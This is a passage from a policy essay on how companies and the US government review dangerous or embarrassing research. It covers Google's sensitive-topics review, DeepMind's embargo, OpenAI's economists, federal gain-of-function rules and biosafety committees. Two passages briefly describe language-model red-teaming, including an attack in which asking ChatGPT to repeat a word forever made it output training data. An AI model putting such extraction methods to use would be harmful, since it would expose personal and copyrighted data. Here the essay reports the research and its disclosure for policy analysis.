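Those are ordinary referees' comments, which authors can usually address by adding a few paragraphs and citations. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said, and told Google she would leave unless it met her conditions. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email in which she complained that she could hear the feedback only when her manager read it to her from a confidential document. Google refused and says she resigned, but she says it fired her.

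Gebru could appeal only to the managers who had made the decision. A scientist can submit a paper that one journal rejects to another, but an employer's refusal applies to every journal. The conference's referees accepted Gebru's paper, and it came out in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

### Google's list of sensitive topics

A few weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had added a second layer of review that year. Researchers now had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain topics. The story, which ran in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), drew on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews with staff. Three employees said the policy had begun in June. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through it.

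Google's list of topics had dozens of entries, including China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion, insurance, self-driving vehicles, face analysis, bias in Google's own services, and sorting people by race, gender or politics. The first step was to check a project against this list, a written rule that anyone could apply in a minute. The second step was entirely discretionary, because the policy, as Reuters described it, set no test for what an author could publish about a listed topic.

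Reuters found at least three cases in which reviewers asked authors not to portray Google's technology negatively. It compared earlier wording with the published text.

| Subject of the paper | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content, as YouTube's does | "Concerns" about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation | The systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content"; no mention of Google products |
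| AI for understanding a foreign language | Google Translate was making mistakes | The authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, corrected inaccurate translations |
| Language models that repeat their training data | The leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | The legal risks are gone, but the main finding remains |

A senior manager had told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in the first paper, while adding that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft warned that these systems could spread disinformation, but the published version credited them with promoting accurate information, which suggests that the advice affected more than style.

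The paper on training data comes closest to a real hazard. Its authors showed that an outsider could make a language model output personal details and copyrighted text from its training data. One employee described the review as a "long-haul" of more than 100 emails, whereas Gebru's paper had cleared its first review in a day. In February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, one of the authors, wrote in an internal email that the company's lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Reuters obtained the email, and Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work* also covered it. Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone, and said they had found legal terms that the authors used inaccurately.

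Misused legal terms are a good reason to cut a claim about European law, but they don't explain why "danger" had to be changed to "risk." The published paper also explained the attack in enough detail for others to repeat it. In the bird flu case, the advisers had wanted to publish the conclusions and remove the methods. Google's reviewers left the method in and softened the description of the harm, so it seems unlikely that they were trying to protect the public from the attack.

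Google executives promised changes at a staff meeting that month. They said they were trying out a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, and that most papers would not need extra vetting, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Dean conceded that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and asked a senior colleague to clarify the rules. Google had to sort projects somehow, since its researchers had worked on more than 1,000 in the previous year, too many to exchange 100 emails about each. But a better questionnaire only improves the choice of papers to examine, and doesn't limit what a reviewer can object to afterwards.

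### DeepMind's embargo

In 2023 Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind and assigned the combined lab to work on Gemini, its competitor to ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's edge over competitors. Under the reported rules, DeepMind could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers had to convince several people before they could publish anything.

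The Financial Times also described two papers that DeepMind had blocked. One compared Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4, and the other revealed weaknesses in ChatGPT. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind stopped work like the ChatGPT paper to avoid seeming hostile.

DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. It said it still published hundreds of papers a year and that the new process spared researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they could publish. According to the summary in joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind also said it followed a responsible disclosure policy for security flaws. Such a policy, like Project Zero's 90-day rule, gives the affected company time to fix a flaw before it is made public.

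DeepMind had at least once let its staff expose a competitor's flaw, under a rule with a deadline. In 2023 a team that included Carlini found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it output passages of its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. Such a deadline can explain a three-month delay but not a permanent block, unless the flaw was one that OpenAI could not fix.

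Carlini left DeepMind for Anthropic a month before the Financial Times story. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that approval to publish had become considerably harder to get over the years, and that he had published only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He kept the details of his complaints private. If he was right, a paper's chances depended partly on how stubborn its author was and how much the company wanted to keep him. A junior researcher with the same result might have given up, and no outsider would have known the paper existed.

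Researchers who can leave put some pressure on a strict reviewer. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an estimate by the data company Zeki that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one it lost in mid-2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. It also coincided with enormous pay offers from competitors and frustration over the lab's turn towards products, and current and former staff cited pay and products when *Fortune* asked about the departures. Even if the publication rules did drive people away, this pressure works against justified delays too, because a researcher may resent a six-month delay just as much when the reviewer has a good safety reason for it.

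Other companies have also become more secretive. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described a general habit among AI companies of withholding research they might once have shared.

### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as the jobs it might replace. At least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarise the Wired story.

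OpenAI replied that its economists did rigorous work to help the public understand AI's effects, including the disruption it might cause. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also build solutions, because it was more than a research institution and people expected it to take responsibility for the effects of the technology it was putting into the world.

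Kwon's argument is a reason to do more than publish, but it is hard to see how it could be a reason to publish less, because governments and workers need the bad news to prepare for it. A forecast of job losses also doesn't give anyone a weapon, so OpenAI could not plausibly have held one back for safety. If the accusation is true, the motive is therefore clearer than in the other two episodes, but this episode is also the least documented. Reuters could compare drafts at Google, and the Financial Times could describe particular blocked papers. Wired's sources described a reluctance, which may not leave a rejected manuscript behind, because economists who expect trouble over a gloomy result may choose another question.

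The harm from this kind of filtering builds up across many papers, even if each published study is accurate. Suppose a company's economists complete 20 studies, and 10 of them find serious job losses. The company publishes all 10 reassuring studies and 4 of the others. Readers then see serious job losses in 4 of 14 studies, or 29%, although half of the 20 completed studies found them.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on preparing for highly capable AI, said when he resigned in October 2024 that he had helped write several versions of the company's publication policies. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing, but OpenAI's had become too much for him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team, which had included the economists. OpenAI keeps its publication policies internal, so outsiders cannot check Cunningham's complaint against them.

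### Safety and reputation in one review

Company review is vulnerable to capture by commercial interests because the same people, in the same meeting, can stop a paper for endangering the public or for endangering the company. They may also have to withhold their reasons, because even a short explanation can point attackers to an unfixed flaw, as the NSA's advice may have done. A reviewer with a commercial motive can therefore refuse to explain a decision and sound just as responsible.

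DeepMind could have blocked the ChatGPT paper for at least three reasons. It may have wanted to protect ChatGPT's users while OpenAI fixed the flaws, feared that OpenAI would retaliate by publishing Gemini's flaws, or thought the paper was poor. Simply wanting to make Google look good seems an unlikely motive, because it would have favoured publication. Scientists who worked there believed that DeepMind feared retaliation. Their view is some evidence, but they may not have known everything the decision-makers knew.

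Outsiders could better judge why a company refused to publish a paper if they could see what it did with the paper afterward. A company worried about a hazard would normally warn whoever could fix the flaw, then release the paper once it was fixed. It would cut instructions for exploiting the flaw before it cut criticism. A company worried about competitors would tell nobody and wait until the result had lost its commercial value. The fixed six-month embargo therefore looks commercial, because a competitive lead fades on a roughly predictable schedule, unlike a danger. The Financial Times's sources also gave a commercial reason for it. For most withheld papers, though, outsiders have no such information and may not know that the paper exists.

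Google's list did not solve this problem because it only determined which papers got extra scrutiny. The National Research Council's list of dangerous experiments had the same limit, but its drafters had at least chosen the entries for their danger. None of the topics that Reuters named is a weapon, and they look more like subjects that could bring Google bad press, lawsuits or trouble with governments. One of them, bias in Google's services, covers the research that the company had most reason to dislike. Part of the capture was therefore in the rule itself, before any reviewer made a decision. Google kept the list on internal webpages, so critics could not examine its slant until someone leaked it.

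It also matters who does the reviewing. Lawyers and public relations staff are there to protect the company, and they can do that job honestly and still produce the edits in the table. In April 2024 Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving research teams that worked on responsible AI into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026 it reversed course. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that about 90 people on DeepMind's responsibility team were to join the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Staff told managers that the move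 would make them less independent. The people who measure the hazards now share a boss with the people who defend the company in public, though there is no evidence yet that this has changed a test result or stopped a paper.

Former employees might reveal bad decisions, as Carlini and Cunningham did to some extent. But in November 2026 the Washington Post reported that many DeepMind staff in London had signed agreements not to disparage the company. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that dozens of them joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that one thought it was meant to intimidate people whether or not a court would enforce it. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new employees. The older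 contracts remain in dispute.

### The case for letting companies decide

Companies can act fast. If a researcher finds a way to break a model's safeguards, a manager can bring in engineers that afternoon to work on a fix, while an outside panel would first have to sign confidentiality agreements and learn how the system works. Company reviewers also know things that outsiders don't. They may know that a fix is a week away, that the attack also works on an unreleased model, or that two harmless-looking papers would be dangerous together. An outside panel would have to get these facts from the company, just as the flu board had to rely partly on flu researchers.

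Responsible disclosure depends on this discretion too. Somebody has to decide whom to warn, how long to wait, and whether the fix works.

Publication review may also make some research possible. AI companies pay people to look for faults in their own products, using data and models that universities can't get, and they might well fund less of this work if they had no say over publication. The training-data paper was worth having even with softer language, because other scientists could read the method and test it on other models. This argument is weaker for OpenAI's economists, since nobody outside the company knows what the public lost.

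Companies have good reasons to review their researchers' work, but those reasons do little to justify involving public relations staff. A security team knows the unpublished facts, could handle the urgent cases, and can arrange disclosure with other companies. Lawyers are harder to leave out because a paper can break a contract or a privacy law, but they can identify an illegal disclosure without deciding how the rest of the paper is worded.

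### What the companies have put in writing

The leading companies publish criteria for releasing models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each describe dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, and the precautions the company will take if a model has them. Google's yearly report on responsible AI (Google, 2026) also describes how the company tests its models and products.

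None of the three companies appears to have published similar criteria for withholding a research finding. A threshold for models is not a substitute, because a finding can be dangerous even if the model that produced it is not released, as with the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026.

Anthropic has come closest to a public rule on what to publish. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. Carlini, who discussed the matter with staff before he joined, understood that the company treats safety as research and publishes it, since safety should not be a competitive advantage. This principle is clear for most papers, but it does not settle whether to publish a safety study whose result is itself hazardous, such as a cheap way to strip the safeguards from any model. Carlini was relying on assurances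 from more than twenty hours of conversation, and he said he did not know whether anyone else would get the same ones.

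## US federal rules on dangerous biology and their exemption for computer-only work

Unlike the AI companies, the US government has published its criteria for dangerous research, at least in biology. Since 2012 it has made them a condition of federal research funding. Scientists who ignore them can lose grants, but laboratories that take no federal money mostly don't have to follow them. The first version covered 15 named agents and toxins. The current one, dated 20 July 2026, covers any pathogen but exempts nearly all research done only on computers.

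### From fifteen agents to any pathogen

The government issued its first policy on 29 March 2012, the day before its advisory board changed its mind about the bird flu papers. It required federal agencies to look for dangerous dual-use research among the projects they funded, and a second policy, in September 2014, required universities to look too. Both applied only to work that used one of 15 listed agents, such as Ebola virus or highly pathogenic bird flu, and that scientists could reasonably expect to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Anyone could check whether an agent was on the list, but predicting the effects took scientific judgment. So did the last step, when reviewers decided whether someone could directly misapply the results to cause serious harm.

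Before finalizing the 2014 policy, the White House asked the public about its scope. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) records 18 comments on widening it, of which 11 preferred the proposed scope or a narrower one. Two commenters wanted to include computer experiments on the listed agents. One suggested dropping the list and reviewing any research that might produce one of the seven effects, which is roughly what the government did twelve years later. In 2014, the office kept the narrow scope because this kind of review was new to many institutions.

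Meanwhile, the federal government had begun to treat gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, separately from other experiments. Reason (2025) recounts that the Obama administration paused funding in 2014 for such work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. In 2017 the first Trump administration let funding resume, provided that a panel in the health department reviewed the riskiest experiments.

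The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the earlier rules into two categories. Category 1 used a much longer list of agents and nine experimental outcomes. Category 2, for the most serious work, had no list and covered any pathogen likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease, along with any pathogen that an experiment might turn into one. For both categories, reviewers had to decide whether a dangerous outcome was "reasonably anticipated", meaning that scientists in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". This excluded outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy also listed some work that would usually fall outside Category 2, including disease surveillance and vaccine production.

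The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's notice on how to apply the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. The replacement arrived more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

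During the gap, NIH worked from the definition in the order. As quoted by the University of Maine, the definition begins with research that alters a disease-causing agent "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern and suspended the rest. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. The drafters of the 2024 policy had deliberately left the tuberculosis bacterium off their list. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But it kills more than a million people a year, and a laboratory could make it harder to treat, so one could argue for including it. The 2024 list had settled the question in advance. Without the list, officials could decide the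 other way, and researchers learned of the decision when their funding stopped.

### Neither single nor clear

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers work on a biological agent that is meant to produce one of seven outcomes, does produce one, or carries a "substantial risk" of producing one. It applies only if the work also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A second tier, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the same outcomes. Agencies can fund this work only after an independent review.

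*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), praises the policy for replacing several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". The policy's drafters describe a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach.

The drafters' description is about half right. They abolished the list of agents, although Category 2 already had no such list in 2024. They kept a list of outcomes that is almost the same as the one from 2012, and they added a list of foreign entities, discussed below.

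The health department's description is less accurate. One document does now replace four, and every agency must use it, but it contains two tests with different thresholds. The drafters never defined "substantial risk", the phrase that separates a ban from a review. They did define "has the potential", copying the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated" word for word, but neither tier's definition uses "has the potential". Readers can only guess that "could potentially" was meant to have the same meaning and that "substantial" means something more.

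Suppose three reviewers agree that an experiment has a 3% chance of making an animal virus spread between people. They could all read the policy correctly and still reach different decisions. One could consider 3% highly unlikely and pass the project without review. Another could call it non-trivial and send the project to the independent body. The third could consider a 3% chance of a pandemic virus substantial and conclude that the government can't fund the project at all.

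The second half of the definition, which covers significant consequences, doesn't narrow it much. These consequences can include a surge in hospital admissions, trade losses for an important farm product, or combined effects on sectors such as energy, tourism and fishing. Under a footnote to the ban, reviewers should also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. So whether an experiment is banned depends partly on how useful it is, and an applicant who presents it as vaccine research may get a different answer from one who presents it as basic virology.

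Under the 2014 rule, scientists checked a list before anyone had to make a judgment, so a scientist working on an unlisted fungus could stop there. Now every life sciences project at a federally funded institution must be assessed against the definitions, though most are far from dangerous. In *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, the law firm Butler Snow advised institutions to start preparing before agencies issued any guidance. As Kaplow would expect, the government saved itself the work of drafting a list and passed that work on to grant applicants.

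### From the researcher's signature to the review body

Under the 2026 policy, the scientist who leads a project is the first to decide whether the work falls into either tier. She must decide before applying for federal money and sign a written attestation of her answer. She has to consider biological, physical, technological, informational and "epistemic" risks, though the drafters don't explain the last term.

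If she thinks the work might qualify, she turns to her institutional review entity. Universities have had such committees since the 2014 policy. The new version must have at least five members who know enough biology to judge the work and have no conflict of interest in it. It is separate from the biosafety committee, though the two can share members. She and the committee write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A designated official certifies, "under penalty of law", that each of the institution's applications is truthful.

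The funding agency then checks the attestations for proposals it is considering, and looks for dangerous work that the researcher and her university missed. If a proposal falls into the "potential" tier, the agency asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. It sends both to the single independent third-party review body that serves the whole government. Its members are to include officials and experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. They should answer within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days in an emergency or when national security requires it.

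The review body only makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. The drafters did not explain what happens if the two disagree about whether a project is banned. They also contradicted themselves by describing the risk plan, which accompanies potential dangerous gain-of-function research, as "not a plan on how to allow for" such research.

If the project receives funding, the university committee reviews it at least once a year. A researcher who finds that her work may have crossed into the banned tier must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The review body can also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but it has no required minimum.

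A single review body should judge cases more consistently than a separate panel in each department would. But hundreds of universities decide which cases reach it, each with its own committee and its own idea of a substantial risk. Two universities could easily make opposite attestations about identical projects, and the review body would probably see only one of them. The agencies are supposed to catch the other, but they could miss it if they don't read it closely enough.

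The procedure is also at risk of capture by applicants and by the White House. The researcher and her university both want the grant, and they write the assessment on which the review body relies. The White House must approve every agency's implementation plan, and because key terms are undefined, whoever holds office can widen or narrow the ban through the guidance without changing the policy.

### Which mistakes the penalties encourage

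A researcher or institution that breaks the 2026 policy can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. These penalties apply to deliberately false attestations and to failure to "recognize and report" dangerous research that nobody planned, so an honest mistake could seriously damage a scientist's career. Grant terms must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses and a whistleblower to sue and keep a share.

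There is no penalty for flagging a harmless project, which would seem to encourage false positives, but the strength of that incentive depends on who is deciding. Suppose a flag delays a grant by three months, auditors check a quarter of attestations, and a project loses five years of funding if they find a wrong "no". A researcher who cares only about her own grant benefits from flagging it only if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that auditors would disagree with her "no", because 20% of a quarter of 60 months is 3 months. If her university holds 300 federal life-science grants and could lose them all, then on the same assumptions it should want her to flag the project if that chance is above about 0.07%.

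These figures are invented, and real agencies would rarely impose the maximum penalty. Even so, the gap between the two thresholds is so large that universities will probably insist on flagging anything doubtful, and the one review body will get a long queue of harmless projects. A scientist can avoid the queue by dropping the topic. A harmless project dropped this way is also a false positive, and a worse one, because nobody counts it.

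The penalties do less to prevent false negatives, because they won't deter a researcher who sincerely fails to see a danger. Even at the maximum audit rate, a proposal with a wrong negative attestation has a three in four chance of not being randomly audited. A researcher who realises halfway through a project that the first attestation was wrong also faces an awkward choice about whether to report it, since the drafters promise no leniency for prompt reporting.

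### Deadlines and reactions

The single review body was due by 18 October 2026, but the government does not appear to have announced one. Agencies had until 17 November to publish guidance for universities and the list of foreign entities of concern. Harvard Medical School's tracker of rule changes, *Immediate*, still listed the policy among future changes to watch when it added an item dated 16 November, and it advised institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance. That was a day before the deadline, so it doesn't show whether the agencies met it. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and name their responsible officials. If the guidance comes late, they will have to train staff to apply definitions that the agencies haven't explained.

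The delay matters most to the scientists whose projects NIH suspended in 2025. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the projects would stay paused until the guidance and review mechanisms were in place. Some of the scientists have therefore been waiting more than a year for a body that could assess whether their work is dangerous.

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy in the Wall Street Journal. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes his three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedicine must watch for risks, and researchers, institutions and funders will be held accountable for how they do so. Few critics would dispute these principles, and most of the criticism has concerned the policy's text.

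Even some people who wanted tighter rules have criticized the policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of high-risk pathogen research, thinks it could turn out either too loose or too strict because it is so unclear how officials will apply it, according to 虎嗅网. SEJ's news digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes the same fear among other supporters of regulation. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, went further and said the policy was meant to chill all research into infectious disease. Her claim about motive is hard to check, and the health department denies that it intends to impede basic or applied research. But the penalties could have that effect whatever the drafters intended.

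The ASM, the microbiologists' society whose journals screen papers for dual-use concerns, objected to the breadth of the banned categories. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness." The experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also worried about preparing for the next outbreak. These critics are right that a ban has drawbacks, but better facilities reduce only the risk of an accident, not the risk that someone copies a published method.

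### The exemption for computer-only work

None of the policies has required institutions to review computer-only research for its dangers. In 2014 the government decided against including such research. In 2024 it encouraged institutions to review computational work that could lead to models "directly enabling the design of" an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent. The advice was voluntary and covered work regardless of who funded it.

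The 2026 drafters dropped that advice and exempted purely computational research, which "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", even if it uses software to design new forms of biological agents. The policy applies in full once a proposal includes plans to make or alter an agent that falls into either tier, wherever the design came from. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both biology and AI, but the policy gives the group no power to stop anything.

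There are good reasons to exempt computer-only work. The exemption is the clearest rule in the document, because a reviewer only has to ask whether anyone plans to make or change an organism. A design on a screen can't infect anybody, and many designs fail when someone builds them. Much of modern biology also happens on computers, so including it would overwhelm the review body with harmless projects. The administration also wants more of this work, and in November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission to use AI to speed up research.

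The exemption fits badly with the rest of the policy, though. The policy counts an "information hazard", meaning harm that comes from spreading knowledge, among the serious consequences of laboratory work. An experiment may therefore be banned because it would show which mutations let a virus escape immunity. Research that uses a model to predict the same mutations is exempt, although the model may give that knowledge to far more people. The review of laboratory work also applies only to laboratories that depend on federal money, so it doesn't cover someone who downloads the model and works in a private or foreign laboratory without such funding.

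### One protein model under three policies

Suppose an American team with a federal grant trains a model to redesign a surface protein of seasonal flu so that existing antibodies no longer recognise it. The team wants to help vaccine makers prepare for future strains. In a second version of the project, the team also puts the best design into a live virus and tests it. In a third, it does no laboratory work but builds the model with a foreign institute on the government's list.

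| | 2014 policy | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | Not covered | Voluntary review by the university | Exempt |
| Model, then a test in live virus | Not covered, because seasonal flu is not one of the 15 agents | Department-level review if experts would expect a virus with pandemic potential; funding possible | Banned if it could seriously harm society; otherwise the agency may fund it |
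| Model built with a listed foreign partner | Not covered | Same as the model alone | Banned |

In 2014 the laboratory test, which would make a flu virus that evades immunity, would not have triggered either policy, because the starting virus was harmless enough to be left off the list. The 2024 drafters fixed this by considering what the virus might become. Under the 2026 rules, the vague words "substantial risk" don't matter here, because the team is openly seeking one of the seven outcomes. The decision then depends on whether a new flu strain could seriously harm society and how much the vaccine research is worth, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about both. If the team tested only an isolated fragment of the protein, which can't cause disease, the work would probably fall outside the ban.

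The first and third projects produce the same model, equally open to misuse, but get opposite verdicts in 2026. The 2024 policy also had a list of countries, and NIH's notice on applying it named China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. But NIH refused money there only for research in Category 1 or 2, so a reviewer still had to find a biological danger first. In 2026 the partner's identity is enough for a refusal. The government would refuse to fund a joint model for designing better laundry enzymes, while the immunity-evading flu model is exempt if Americans build it alone. There may be sound reasons to keep federal money away from certain foreign institutes, and funders apply similar lists in other fields, but the list doesn't help determine whether a model is dangerous.

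Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Use Capabilities of Concern of Biological AI Models*, propose assessing models by what they can do. They draw on decades of experience with dangerous experiments to identify the abilities that deserve attention, such as designing virus variants that escape immunity, or changes that help a pathogen spread within or between species. They want developers to test for these abilities before release, giving priority to those that could lead to a pandemic. Under this approach, the flu model would get the same scrutiny with or without a foreign partner, and the enzyme model would pass quickly.

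Their categories closely resemble the outcomes on the government's own lists, so the government could adopt them without a new definition of danger. They would still be a standard rather than a rule, because someone would have to decide how often a model's designs must work before it "can" design an immune-evading virus, and whether a model that fails today could succeed after a user retrains it. Testers can safely gather some of the evidence, for example by withholding recent flu strains from the model and checking whether it predicts the mutations that later arose. The most reliable test would be to build one of the new viruses in a laboratory, but the 2026 policy could well bar federal money for that.

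## Institutional biosafety committees

Most experiments with microbes or altered genes fall well outside the federal ban. Before such an experiment begins, an institutional biosafety committee at the scientist's own university, hospital or company checks whether the laboratory can safely contain what it will handle. These committees worry mainly about accidents, such as an infected technician or an escaped mouse. The institutional review entities are responsible for looking for deliberate misuse.

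### Risk groups and containment levels

In 1976, soon after scientists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, NIH wrote its first guidelines for this work. The current NIH Guidelines still cover only research with spliced or synthetic DNA and RNA, at institutions that receive NIH support for it. Each institution must appoint a committee of at least five people who together have enough expertise to judge the risks. At least two must have no other tie to the institution, so that they can represent the surrounding community. Many committees also include the biological safety officer, who inspects laboratories and investigates accidents.

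The guidelines sort microbes into four risk groups. Group 1 microbes don't make healthy adults ill, and group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Microbes in groups 3 and 4 cause serious or fatal disease, and for group 4 there is usually no treatment. A separate scale, biosafety levels 1 to 4, describes laboratories, from an ordinary bench to a sealed suite where staff may wear air-supplied suits.

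Anyone can look up a microbe's risk group, so that step follows a written rule, but choosing the biosafety level takes judgment. Scientists and committees start from the risk group and then consider what the experiment involves, such as needles, sprays, large volumes or genetic changes that make the microbe more or less dangerous. Work with a group 3 microbe often belongs at level 3, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which sets out a draft replacement for the guidelines, stresses that the right level may be higher or lower.

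A committee may require a higher containment level on its own authority, but it currently needs NIH's approval to set a lower one, according to a table in NIH (2026) that compares the guidelines with the draft. NIH therefore checks local judgment when a mistake could infect someone, but not when it would only waste money.

### An ordinary protocol

NIH's draft template for committee minutes includes an example in which a neuroscientist wants to silence certain nerve cells in mice. She plans to inject the mice with a disabled virus, called AAV, carrying the gene for the light chain of tetanus toxin, the part of the toxin that stops nerve cells from signalling.

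She begins with her own risk assessment and proposes a biosafety level. AAV normally belongs to risk group 1, but the current guidelines make an exception when it carries a gene for a toxin, so she can't choose the level just by looking up the virus. The light chain alone is much less dangerous than the whole toxin because it can't easily enter nerve cells, but here the virus would carry the gene into them. The committee's main reassurance is that the gene is designed to work only in cells that make Cre, an enzyme that scientists can engineer mice to produce. People don't make Cre, so a technician who pricked her finger should come to no harm.

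Members then discuss the remaining hazards, mostly needles and struggling mice, and check that the staff have the right training. They can approve the project, approve it with conditions or defer it until the scientist answers their questions. In NIH's example, they require level 2 for the injections and the next 72 hours, along with extra care with needles and restraint, and allow level 1 housing afterwards. Another committee could keep the mice at level 2 for a week without misreading any rule. The mice in the template's other experiment, which uses a disabled dog virus, are housed at level 2.

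### What a committee sees of an AI project

If the neuroscientist had used an AI model to design a better virus, the committee would review the virus but not normally the model, its training data, its other designs or who can download it. The draft replacement covers research "in laboratory settings", so a team that designs toxins on a computer without making any would have nothing to register.

Once a design reaches the laboratory, the committee has to estimate its risk. Under NIH's method, reviewers first look up the risk group of every organism that contributed genetic material and consider the highest one. They assume at first that each piece will work as it did in its original host, then consider what the pieces might do together. A protein that an AI model designed from scratch may have no source organism to look up.

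The draft partly covers this case. Its definition of a "novel agent" includes organisms made with synthetic biology and AI, and if a novel agent has no containment level, the committee can't approve the work until NIH sets one. But a designed protein made in harmless laboratory bacteria looks more like routine genetic engineering, which the draft lets one committee member approve alone. If the protein turned out to be toxic, it probably wouldn't be on the government's list of the most dangerous toxins, and one member could also approve work with unlisted toxins. That member could send the project to the full committee, but would first have to suspect a problem.

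NIH does add categories for new technologies, but slowly. In April 2024, it amended the guidelines to set minimum containment for gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a population faster than normal inheritance would (NIH, 2024). That was about nine years after scientists first built gene drives with the editing tool CRISPR, and AI-designed proteins are arriving too fast for updates at that pace to keep up.

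### Staffing and consistency

*The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national survey of how institutions organise this work, found that 57% had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, compared with 86% for the committee that reviews animal research and 85% for the one that reviews research on people. Although biosafety committees were the least likely of the three to have full-time support, most respondents said theirs also reviewed hazards that the NIH Guidelines don't cover.

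Another survey, in March 2024, went to 1,096 biosafety professionals, and 541 answered at least part of it. Of the 392 American respondents who gave the size of their institution's biosafety and biosecurity team, 168 (43%) reported two people or fewer. Respondents from one-person teams rated their institution's system for reporting rule-breaking at 3.32 out of 5 on average, against 3.99 for teams of five or more. Only 20% of the one-person teams looked for dual-use dangers beyond what federal policy then required, compared with 56% of the largest teams.

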